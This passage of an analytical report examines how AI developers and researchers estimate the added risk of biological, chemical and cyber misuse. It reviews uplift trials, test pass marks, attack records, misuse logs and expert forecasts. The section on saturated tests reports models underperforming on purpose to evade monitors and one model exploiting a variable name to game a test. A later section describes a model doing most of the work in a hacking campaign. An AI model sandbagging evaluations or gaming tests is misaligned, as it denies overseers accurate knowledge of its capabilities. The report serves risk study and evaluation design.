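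By this standard, the model gave material help only with radiological plans. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test its help no longer counted as material. Biology showed the least sign of uplift, even though the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology cases. In at least one of the four areas, AI significantly improved either new plans or revisions and made the other kind worse. A trial that tested only one kind would have missed this.

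This design is much stronger than that of the 2024 studies, but its definition of material uplift is too coarse for the risk thresholds discussed earlier. The cutoff is a tenth of the range, or 10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%. If AI raised a plan's chance of success by 9 points, the uplift would not count as material. Yet with one serious attempt every two years, it would add 4.5 points to the yearly probability of an attack, which is 450 times a limit of one in 10,000.

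Gupta and colleagues also compared the AI-assisted plans' chances of success with those of real plots. The experts gave the biological plans a 7% chance of releasing an agent, whereas 26% of recorded biological plots had released one. The 7% estimate reflects how good the AI-assisted plans were, not how much AI had improved them. The plans were also written in a day, while a real attacker might spend months revising one.

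### Developers' own trials

AI companies run smaller trials before they release a model. In 2025, Anthropic had novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with eight to ten people in each group. Their plans scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's virology trial, biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a difficult laboratory task. The reported ratios were 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5.

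In a later trial, PhD biologists scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. This ratio of 1.73 is lower than the one for Opus 4.5, although Mythos Preview is the more capable model. Ratios are hard to compare across trials partly because the comparison group's score limits how large the ratio can be. When people without AI score 0.37, even a perfect score with AI gives a ratio of only 2.7.

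None of these trials produced a plan that experts considered fully workable. In June 2026, Anthropic formed five teams to test Claude Mythos 5, each with a biologist, an expert on operations and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of a biological attack, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. In a chemical trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. In groups this small, one unusually good or bad participant can change the average considerably.

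Anthropic also tested whether AI makes up for missing expertise, using a harmless problem about protecting crops from disease. Biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours. In the June test, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outscored all three teams that had one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists scored slightly higher. With five or six teams in each test, the difference could easily be due to chance. AI seems to have narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists, but no team worked without AI, so Anthropic could not measure how much AI added.

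Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them, a panel of experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it offers insights that few people in the world could provide. Biology experts gave it a median of 2, and none of the experts gave it a 4. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemist gave it a 0. The experts rated scenarios they had developed themselves with the model, which leaves more room for bias than the blind grading in Amazon's trial.

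Anthropic nevertheless concluded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, an August 2026 post, that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities not available anywhere else. This is compatible with the flaws in the plans, because a plan can fail even if it is much better than what its author could have written alone.

### Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of probabilities

Graders usually give partial credit, so a plan can earn a good score with one fatal mistake in it. An attack fails if any necessary step fails. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones have worked:

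P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In a hypothetical task with five necessary steps, a plan's score is the average of the chances of success at each step. Without AI, a person has a 40% chance of completing each of the first four steps and a 0.01% chance of completing the fifth. The plan scores 32%, but the chance of completing the whole task is 0.4⁴ × 0.0001, or about one in 390,000.

An AI model then doubles the person's chance at each of the first four steps and does nothing for the fifth. The score doubles to 64%. The chance of success rises sixteenfold, but only to about one in 24,000. If there is one attempt every two years, the model adds about one in 52,000 to the yearly probability of success, well within a limit of one in 10,000.

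Suppose a second model is no better than the first on the early steps but raises the chance of success at the fifth step from 0.01% to 10%. The score rises from 64% to 66%, a difference that a trial with ten people per group would almost certainly miss. But the overall chance of success rises to 4.1%, a thousand times higher than with the first model, and the yearly probability rises by about 2 percentage points. A developer who looked only at scores would have worried about the first model but approved the second.

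Counting critical errors is more informative than adding up points. If such errors occur independently and plans contain six on average, about 0.25% of plans will have none. If the average falls to three, the share rises to 5%, a 20-fold increase. This is only a rough guide, because some attackers would notice and correct their mistakes, and others would make new ones while carrying out the plan.

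Test scores have a similar problem. On an all-or-nothing question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time. At 90% per statement, the score rises to 59%. Human experts score close to 22% on the VCT, and the best recent models score close to 59%. The models' score is more than two and a half times the experts', but it could reflect only a modest improvement in judging each statement. Neither the overall score nor the per-statement accuracy measures how often better judgment would save a failing experiment, which is what matters for risk.

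### How developers choose pass marks

Developers usually base a test's pass mark on experts' scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four biology tests for its High threshold, which concerns help to novices. For three tests, the pass mark is a score that about 80% of tested experts fell below. For the fourth, it is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

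| Test | Pass mark | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Counting them this way determines the result of the tacit knowledge test, where the model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided about 16. If it would have answered those 16 as accurately as the rest, its true score is about 86%, still above the pass mark. Counting every refusal as correct is a sensible precaution, but it means safety training can raise the adjusted score without any gain in knowledge.

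Anthropic's pass mark for the VCT is 22.1%, the experts' average score, while OpenAI's is 31%. The leading models score far above both, so the difference has no practical effect now. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic requires a score above 0.80. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of them, although the older Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic explained that the newer model wrote shorter answers and often left out small steps that the graders rewarded. It did not take the lower score as evidence that the model was less dangerous.

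OpenAI's Critical threshold is helping experts create new threats, and the company tests models for this on unpublished experimental data. It set preliminary pass marks for three new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and GPT-6 Astra scored below all of them. The framework behind Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a threshold based on expected harm, and a test score alone could not show whether a model had crossed it.

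A comparison with experts is easy to understand, but it does not measure how much risk a passing score represents. A model that outscores 80% of virologists on a test might increase the number of successful attacks greatly or not at all.

### Saturated tests and models that recognize them

A test is saturated when it no longer distinguishes between the models that matter, which can happen well before any model gets a perfect score. On the VCT, Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for the less capable Opus 5, all more than twice the experts' average. These scores come from updated testing software. With the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, so the update reversed their order. The differences between the models are no larger than the changes caused by updating the software.

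A saturated test can still confirm that a model is above the pass mark, but it cannot show whether the next model is slightly or much more dangerous. Developers need to know this to estimate added risk. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests for this reason. Anthropic plans to drop a DNA design test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and fail some that would.

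Replacement tests can have faults of their own. One of OpenAI's retired tests gave the model five proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Only one was correct, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some early versions of its models had worked out that there was only one from the name of a variable in the test software. A model that knows this can score 20% by guessing, against a pass mark of 30%.

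Models may also recognize that they are being tested and change their behavior. In experiments where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. Anthropic noticed that even a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training sometimes refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this had little effect on its conclusions. Counting refusals as correct does not account for deliberate wrong answers, which look the same as real mistakes. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it is capable.

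### Why written and laboratory results differ

The Active Site trial estimated AI's effect on a typical laboratory task as a factor of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). If novices answer 5% of questions correctly without AI, Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4 to 5.3 on written tasks. The ranges overlap slightly, so the small size of the laboratory trial could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

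Part of the explanation seems to be that laboratory work requires physical skills that a chatbot cannot supply. Bad advice from the models also contributed to the failures at DNA assembly in the Active Site trial.

Written questions also give the model information that a user would otherwise have to supply. A VCT question describes the experiment and what went wrong, then lists possible explanations. In a laboratory, a novice must first notice that something has gone wrong, then decide which details to mention to the model. Anthropic's testers saw a related problem with Mythos 5.1. People who didn't know how to challenge the model were less likely to catch its mistakes and more likely to carry them forward. An undetected mistake affects only one answer on a test, but it can ruin all the later steps of a laboratory experiment.

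Another possibility is that people with only the internet catch up if they have enough time. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks, while most of Zhang and colleagues' written questions had a 90-minute limit. The evidence for this is mixed. AI gave no advantage on the long task where everyone received the key paper, which suggests that much of its value lies in finding information quickly. However, on most tasks, people without AI barely improved their scores over the hours they spent.

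Hong and colleagues point out that tests may overstate how useful AI is to untrained novices, while their own trial may understate what novices could do if they were better at using it. Both could be true, but they have different consequences for risk, because training and better software could quickly remove a barrier caused by poor use of AI, whereas one caused by a lack of physical skill would last longer. Researchers could start to separate these barriers by giving the same people written questions and the matching laboratory tasks, and by training some of them thoroughly in using AI beforehand.

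## What records of past attacks and incidents can show

Records of past attacks are the most direct evidence of how many people will attempt an attack and how many of them will succeed outside a laboratory. Trials cannot measure either. The records contain few serious biological or chemical attacks, but cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to see changes within weeks.

### Biological and chemical attacks

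Biological attacks by non-state actors have killed very few people, but sources disagree about how many there have been. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 biological terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, or about 0.7 a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk analysis that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and another 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* found 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year.

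Much of the disagreement is about what to count. *Potential biological weapons threats* summarizes a study by W. S. Carus that confirmed about 100 incidents in the twentieth century. Someone obtained an agent in only 29 incidents and used one in only 19. The rest were threats, failed attempts to get an agent or expressions of interest. Most of the 19 were ordinary crimes with no political or religious cause, so a terrorism database would leave them out. An analyst could therefore use the same study to put the number of attacks at 100, 29, 19 or fewer.

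Carus found ten known deaths in all. In the 2015 analysis, the biological crimes caused one death, and only one of the 42 terrorist incidents killed anyone. In that incident, anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, so the case provides little evidence about what novices can do.

Chemical attacks are more common. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counted 353 incidents, with 44 deaths and 996 injuries. It attributes only seven of the deaths to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, although the usual figure is 13 or 14, so its other totals may be low too. Even with the higher toll for Tokyo, no attack in the dataset killed 50 people. The yearly number of incidents fell from a peak of 32 in 2016 to between three and five in 2020 and 2021, so a forecast based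 on the peak year would be at least six times as high as one based on the latest figures.

### How little a quiet record proves

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, which *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines as an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. By the rule of three, 80 years without such an attack show only that the yearly probability was probably below 3/80, or about 4%. If only the past 25 years are relevant, because building a virus used to be much harder, the limit rises to about 11%. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 years without an attack.

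These limits also assume that the risk stays constant, whereas the reason for concern about AI is that it might not. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group is 0.15% now and would be about 1% if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and planning. The probability of ten quiet years is

0.9985¹⁰ = 98.5% at the lower rate, and 0.99¹⁰ = 90% at the higher one

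Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 48% after a decade without an attack. Lowering that to 5% would take about 345 years without one. A single attack in the decade would raise the probability of the higher rate to about 87%, but by then the harm would have happened. A developer therefore can't release a model, wait a few years and treat the absence of an attack as evidence that its estimate was right.

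### Failed plots and near misses

Counting failed attempts does not by itself tighten the upper limit on the yearly chance of success. Suppose there were 80 attempts in 80 years and all of them failed. The chance of success per attempt is then probably below 3/80, and at one attempt a year the yearly limit is again about 4%. If a historian discovers another 80 failed attempts, the limit per attempt halves but the number of attempts per year doubles, so the yearly limit stays the same.

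Failed attempts are more useful for showing where attackers get stuck. In Carus's count, someone obtained an agent in 29% of incidents and used it in two-thirds of those. If AI had doubled the share of people who obtained an agent and changed nothing else, there would have been 38 uses instead of 19. That estimate is probably too high, because people who need AI to obtain an agent may be worse than the others at using it.

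A count of attempts can also show whether more people are trying, but only slowly. If attempts rose from one a year to two, a five-year count would have only about a 54% chance of showing a statistically significant increase at the usual 5% level. Righetti reports that the most common explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is its technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If so, attempts could rise once people believe that AI has made success more likely, and the historical rate would be too low even as an estimate of the first factor in the risk equation.

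The records can both undercount and overcount serious attempts. Someone who fails quietly in a home laboratory may never appear in them, and governments keep some foiled plots secret. But police and prosecutors may describe vague talk as a plot, and Carus found that hoaxes made up most of the increase in incidents in the 1990s. Better surveillance would also increase the number of recorded plots even if no more people were plotting.

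Analysts can also disagree about how close a failed attack came to success. Aum Shinrikyo, the religious group behind the Tokyo attack, spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, according to estimates that Righetti cites. It also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts caused no known deaths. One analyst might conclude that a rich group nearly succeeded but made avoidable mistakes, while another might conclude that even money and trained staff are not enough. Their estimates of how much AI advice would help depend on which interpretation they accept, and one case is not enough to show which is right.

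### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks provide much more data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, as Quinn reported in *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC*. It classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, an increase that chance is very unlikely to explain.

In the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, three officials reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security testers had built to let AI agents look for weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents searched faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost, but that the agency found no new kinds of weakness being exploited. An earlier NCSC assessment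 predicted that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on known but unfixed flaws.

Even with so much data, the agency needed time to see the change. Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

Businesses in Japan must report certain leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The table shows monthly figures for the reports that involved unauthorized access. It is based on a summary of recent leaks by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026).

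| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The 2,094 reports since April also exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff.

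The increase was less uniform across security companies. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which put the rise in October at 30% to 100%. Sygnia saw attacks triple from a year earlier, but Sophos and Huntress saw no change in the number of incidents. Rapid7's incident count rose by 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level.

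### Why the rise does not measure AI's contribution

Some of the Japanese increase may come from how companies report. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. *Double Trouble* points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, so a few large attacks could produce hundreds of reports. The Japanese figures are also preliminary, exclude most financial and telecommunications firms, and count reports by the date they arrived, not the date of the attack. Security firms' figures can double-count too, because a victim turned away by one firm will call another.

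Reporting practices probably do not explain the whole rise, since British officials and most of the surveyed firms also saw one, but causes other than AI could have contributed. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states. A political crisis can lead a state to order more attacks even if its hackers have no new tools. Nationally significant incidents in Britain had also more than doubled a year before the autumn surge. Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* notes that calls to the NCSC for support stayed the same during that earlier rise, so counting calls would not have revealed it.

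Defenders also use AI, which can lower or raise the number of recorded attacks. The number can fall because AI helps defenders fix flaws before anyone exploits them. It can rise because AI helps them detect breaches they would once have missed, and because a published fix can show attackers where to look on systems whose owners have not installed it. A change in the number of recorded attacks therefore reflects AI's help to both attackers and defenders. This combined effect is relevant to the total risk from AI, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk that model would add.

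Evidence that attackers used AI does not show how much of a rise in attacks AI caused. Suppose monthly attacks rise from 100 to 200, and investigators find signs of AI in 80 of the 200. AI may have caused none of the rise, because all 80 attackers might have succeeded without it. It may also have caused the whole rise, if those 80 attackers needed it and so did 20 others whose attacks showed no sign of it. To estimate AI's effect, investigators would need to compare similar attackers with and without AI, or find a change in access to AI that was unrelated to the attackers' plans.

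*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, grades the evidence of AI use in each case. By November 17 it contained 289 reported attacks since 2023, of which 177 were from 2026 and 80 from 2025. It classes 146 as confirmed, for example because a developer's records or recovered prompts show that the attacker used AI. The share of cases in which AI did some of the attacking itself rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. This suggests that attackers have changed how they use AI, although journalists and security firms may find autonomous attacks more interesting to write about. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers, and by its own account the database counts what people noticed and wrote up.

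None of these counts directly measures the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. Most recorded incidents are data leaks or break-ins at single organizations, and the NCSC said ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An attack that cut off power and water to a whole country would probably require skills and access that these attackers did not need. A fivefold rise in common attacks could therefore come with a similar rise in catastrophic ones or with almost no rise in them.

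### Developers' misuse reports and usage logs

AI companies can see some misuse that nobody else can. Their logs may record what a user asked for, which requests the model refused, how often the user tried again and at which stage the user needed help. Several companies publish reports on accounts they have banned. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations by a group it believed had the support of the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that its Claude model did 80–90% of the work and said that a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. A case like this proves that a certain kind of misuse is possible and shows which steps a model can take over.

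A company's published report on misuse covers only the cases the company detected and chose to describe, so it does not show how common misuse is. The company could estimate how many cases it missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 malicious accounts, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's accounts. This suggests that it also found about half of all malicious accounts, which would put the total at about 100 and the number both teams missed at about 30. The estimate is too low if the most careful attackers tend to escape both teams, which seems likely.

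For rare kinds of misuse, false alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are seriously planning a biological attack. If a filter flags nine of the ten and one in 1,000 of the other users, it will flag about 100,000 innocent people, such as students, novelists and biologists. Only about one flagged user in 11,000 will be planning an attack. The number of flagged users therefore can't be used as the number of attempts in the risk equation, and reviewers can't easily correct it because it's hard to tell from a conversation what someone intends to do.

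Many attackers never appear in the logs of the leading AI companies. The British officials said the autumn's attackers were combining their tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. An attacker can run an open model on a private computer, where its developer sees nothing, and a reseller hides who is sending the requests. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike said that many groups do well enough with older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. A drop in misuse on one company's service might mean its safeguards deter attackers, or only that the attackers have moved elsewhere. Logs also usually end before the outcome, so the company may not learn whether its model's advice worked.

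### Mandatory incident reports

New laws will give companies less choice about what to disclose. California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 1, 2027. Common rules could make companies' reports easier to compare and reduce the advantage of staying silent. California must also publish yearly summaries of these reports from 2027, without company names.

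The main limitation of SB 53's incident reports for estimating misuse is the high threshold for reporting. Misuse generally counts as a critical safety incident, which companies must report, only once a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, has caused actual harm. If a company blocks a group halfway through planning an attack, this rule does not require the company to report the case. The reports will therefore include few of the failed attempts that show where attackers get stuck.

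Japan's figures showed a sharp change within weeks because its reporting rule also covers small leaks. A similar rule for AI could require companies to report each serious misuse attempt that got past a safeguard, what stage it reached, and how they discovered it. Analysts would also need to know how many users each service has and when its detection methods change, because better detection would produce more reports even if misuse stayed the same.

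## Expert and superforecaster estimates

When records and trials can't provide an estimate, analysts often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. Some panels also include superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. A panel can consider the whole path to an attack, including parts that no trial covers, such as how many people will try and whether the police will stop them. But such attacks are so rare that the panel's estimates are hard to check.

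### How structured elicitation works

When experts meet to agree on a number, the most senior or confident person may end up choosing it. The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts anonymous. Each expert gives an estimate with reasons, reads the others' answers and has at least one chance to revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues used three rounds with 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They note that repeated rounds also remove disagreements that arise only because experts understood the question differently.

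The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds open discussion. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names, and the experts discuss what the question means and what evidence is relevant, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

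Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over many questions, the true answers should therefore fall into the four ranges in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the observed shares, sᵢ, over N questions:

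D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with very low calibration scores get no weight.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions. The first expert's ranges miss the truth twice, once on each side, and the other true answers fall evenly above and below the expert's middle values. These are the expected proportions, so the calibration score is 1. The second expert's ranges miss eight times, four on each side, so D is about 12.4 and the score is about 0.006. Even if narrower ranges gave the second expert twice the information score, the first expert would get about 80 times as much weight.

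Testing experts on questions with known answers works well when those questions resemble the real one. An expert who can estimate last year's case counts for various diseases has shown good judgment about ranges, but may still be unable to tell a yearly probability of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. Cost is another limitation. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods for combining forecasts, found that more than half the articles it covered used fewer than ten experts.

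### Why small probabilities are hard to judge and to score

People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one cause, the end-of-scale effect. If the true probability is 0.1%, an expert can guess ten percentage points too high but not ten points too low, so mistakes don't cancel out. If nine experts correctly say 0.1% and the tenth says 10%, their average is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true probability.

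How the question is asked can matter even more. In a survey linked to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the organizers ran a follow-up that gave people examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X", the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Experts who already have a view on the subject would probably be swayed less, but the organizers did not run this comparison with experts.

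Answer scales may have a similar effect in expert surveys. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to divide probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The top level included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practices continue, and gave every risk more than a 5% chance even with practical safeguards. If the 24 risks were independent, the estimates with safeguards would imply at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes within five years.

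The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower than that, but it still seems very high. An expert with no idea how to answer might spread the probability evenly and put 20% on catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that another expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The two panels answered different questions, but a developer could pass or fail the same limit depending on which panel's estimate it used.

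Scoring these forecasts is also difficult. Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If a year passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% scores 0.000225, a difference of about 0.0002. On an ordinary question where the event happens, a forecast of 70% beats one of 60% by 0.07, more than 300 times as much. A forecaster's rank in a tournament therefore depends almost entirely on ordinary questions.

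Other scoring rules penalize forecasters more for calling an event nearly impossible if it then happens, but they add no information when it doesn't. A tournament would need about 250 unrelated questions of this kind, with no event in any of them, to favor the 0.3% forecast over the 1.5% one by 20 to 1.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

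Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that AI had gained a particular ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Expert estimates rose by about as much for several other abilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

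In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. The institute found them through leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may know more about the danger than other biologists, but they may also have gone because they were already worried.

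The survey's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first is that companies keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The second is that major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the two safeguards would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk. The remaining 0.1 percentage points of added risk would still be ten times a limit of one in 10,000.

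The difference between the median estimates with and without AI is a poor measure of added risk. Suppose three experts put the risk without AI at 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. With AI, the first expert raises the estimate to 0.9% and the others don't change theirs. The median rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, even though two of the three experts think AI makes no difference. To estimate the added risk, an analyst should calculate each expert's increase first and then pool the increases.

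The experts' estimates also seem to be in the wrong order. An AI model that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus would have shown much more dangerous abilities than one that did well on a written test, yet the median for the virus scenario was lower (1.25% against 1.5%). With 46 experts, the difference could be noise. The experts may also have seen each scenario as a sign of powerful AI in general and given about the same answer to all of them.

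Most participants expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But Williams and colleagues tested existing models with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team of virologists in April 2025, only months after the survey. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second ability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. The participants' dates for these abilities, the easiest part of their forecast to check, were therefore at least five years too late.

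### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial, which compared novices' laboratory work with and without AI, offered a more direct test of such panels. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The table shows the median forecasts of the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

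| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, even though virologists know the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

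The groups were small, however, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (P values from 0.065 to 0.727). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new panels at random from the same forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the draws. All of this evidence also comes from one trial, and a few more successes would have noticeably changed its result.

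The virologists' main error was overestimating novices, both with and without AI. Their median estimates for the two conditions differ by 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters and 15 for the whole panel. A risk estimate depends on how much AI adds, and by that measure the virologists did only slightly worse than the superforecasters. All three differences exceed the upper bound of the trial's 95% confidence interval (6.9 points).

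The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. An outbreak counted as large if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change given how much the median forecaster had overestimated how well novices would do with AI. But novices' laboratory skill is only part of this risk, which also comes from accidents, states and trained attackers.

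Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 people who had forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This is a simple version of Cooke's idea, which gives the best performers equal weight and ignores the rest. Their median risk estimate was 0.18% before the trial's results and 0.10% afterwards. Using only these forecasters would have halved the final estimate. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that taking the top fifth was arbitrary. The group also still disagreed widely before the results, when the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

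The panel also estimated how the results of a repeat trial in 2026 would change the risk of an outbreak. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would rise to 1.3%. But after seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that only 7% of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

In the second survey, forecasters agreed much more closely about the risk. By then they had seen the trial's results, but also one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the risk.

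### Why the 1.5% estimate did not carry over

AI had already matched the top virologists on the test by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey. The earlier panel's median expert had put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level. The new panel's median estimate was also 0.3%.

A consistent forecaster's overall estimate is an average of what the risk would be with and without the new ability:

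0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

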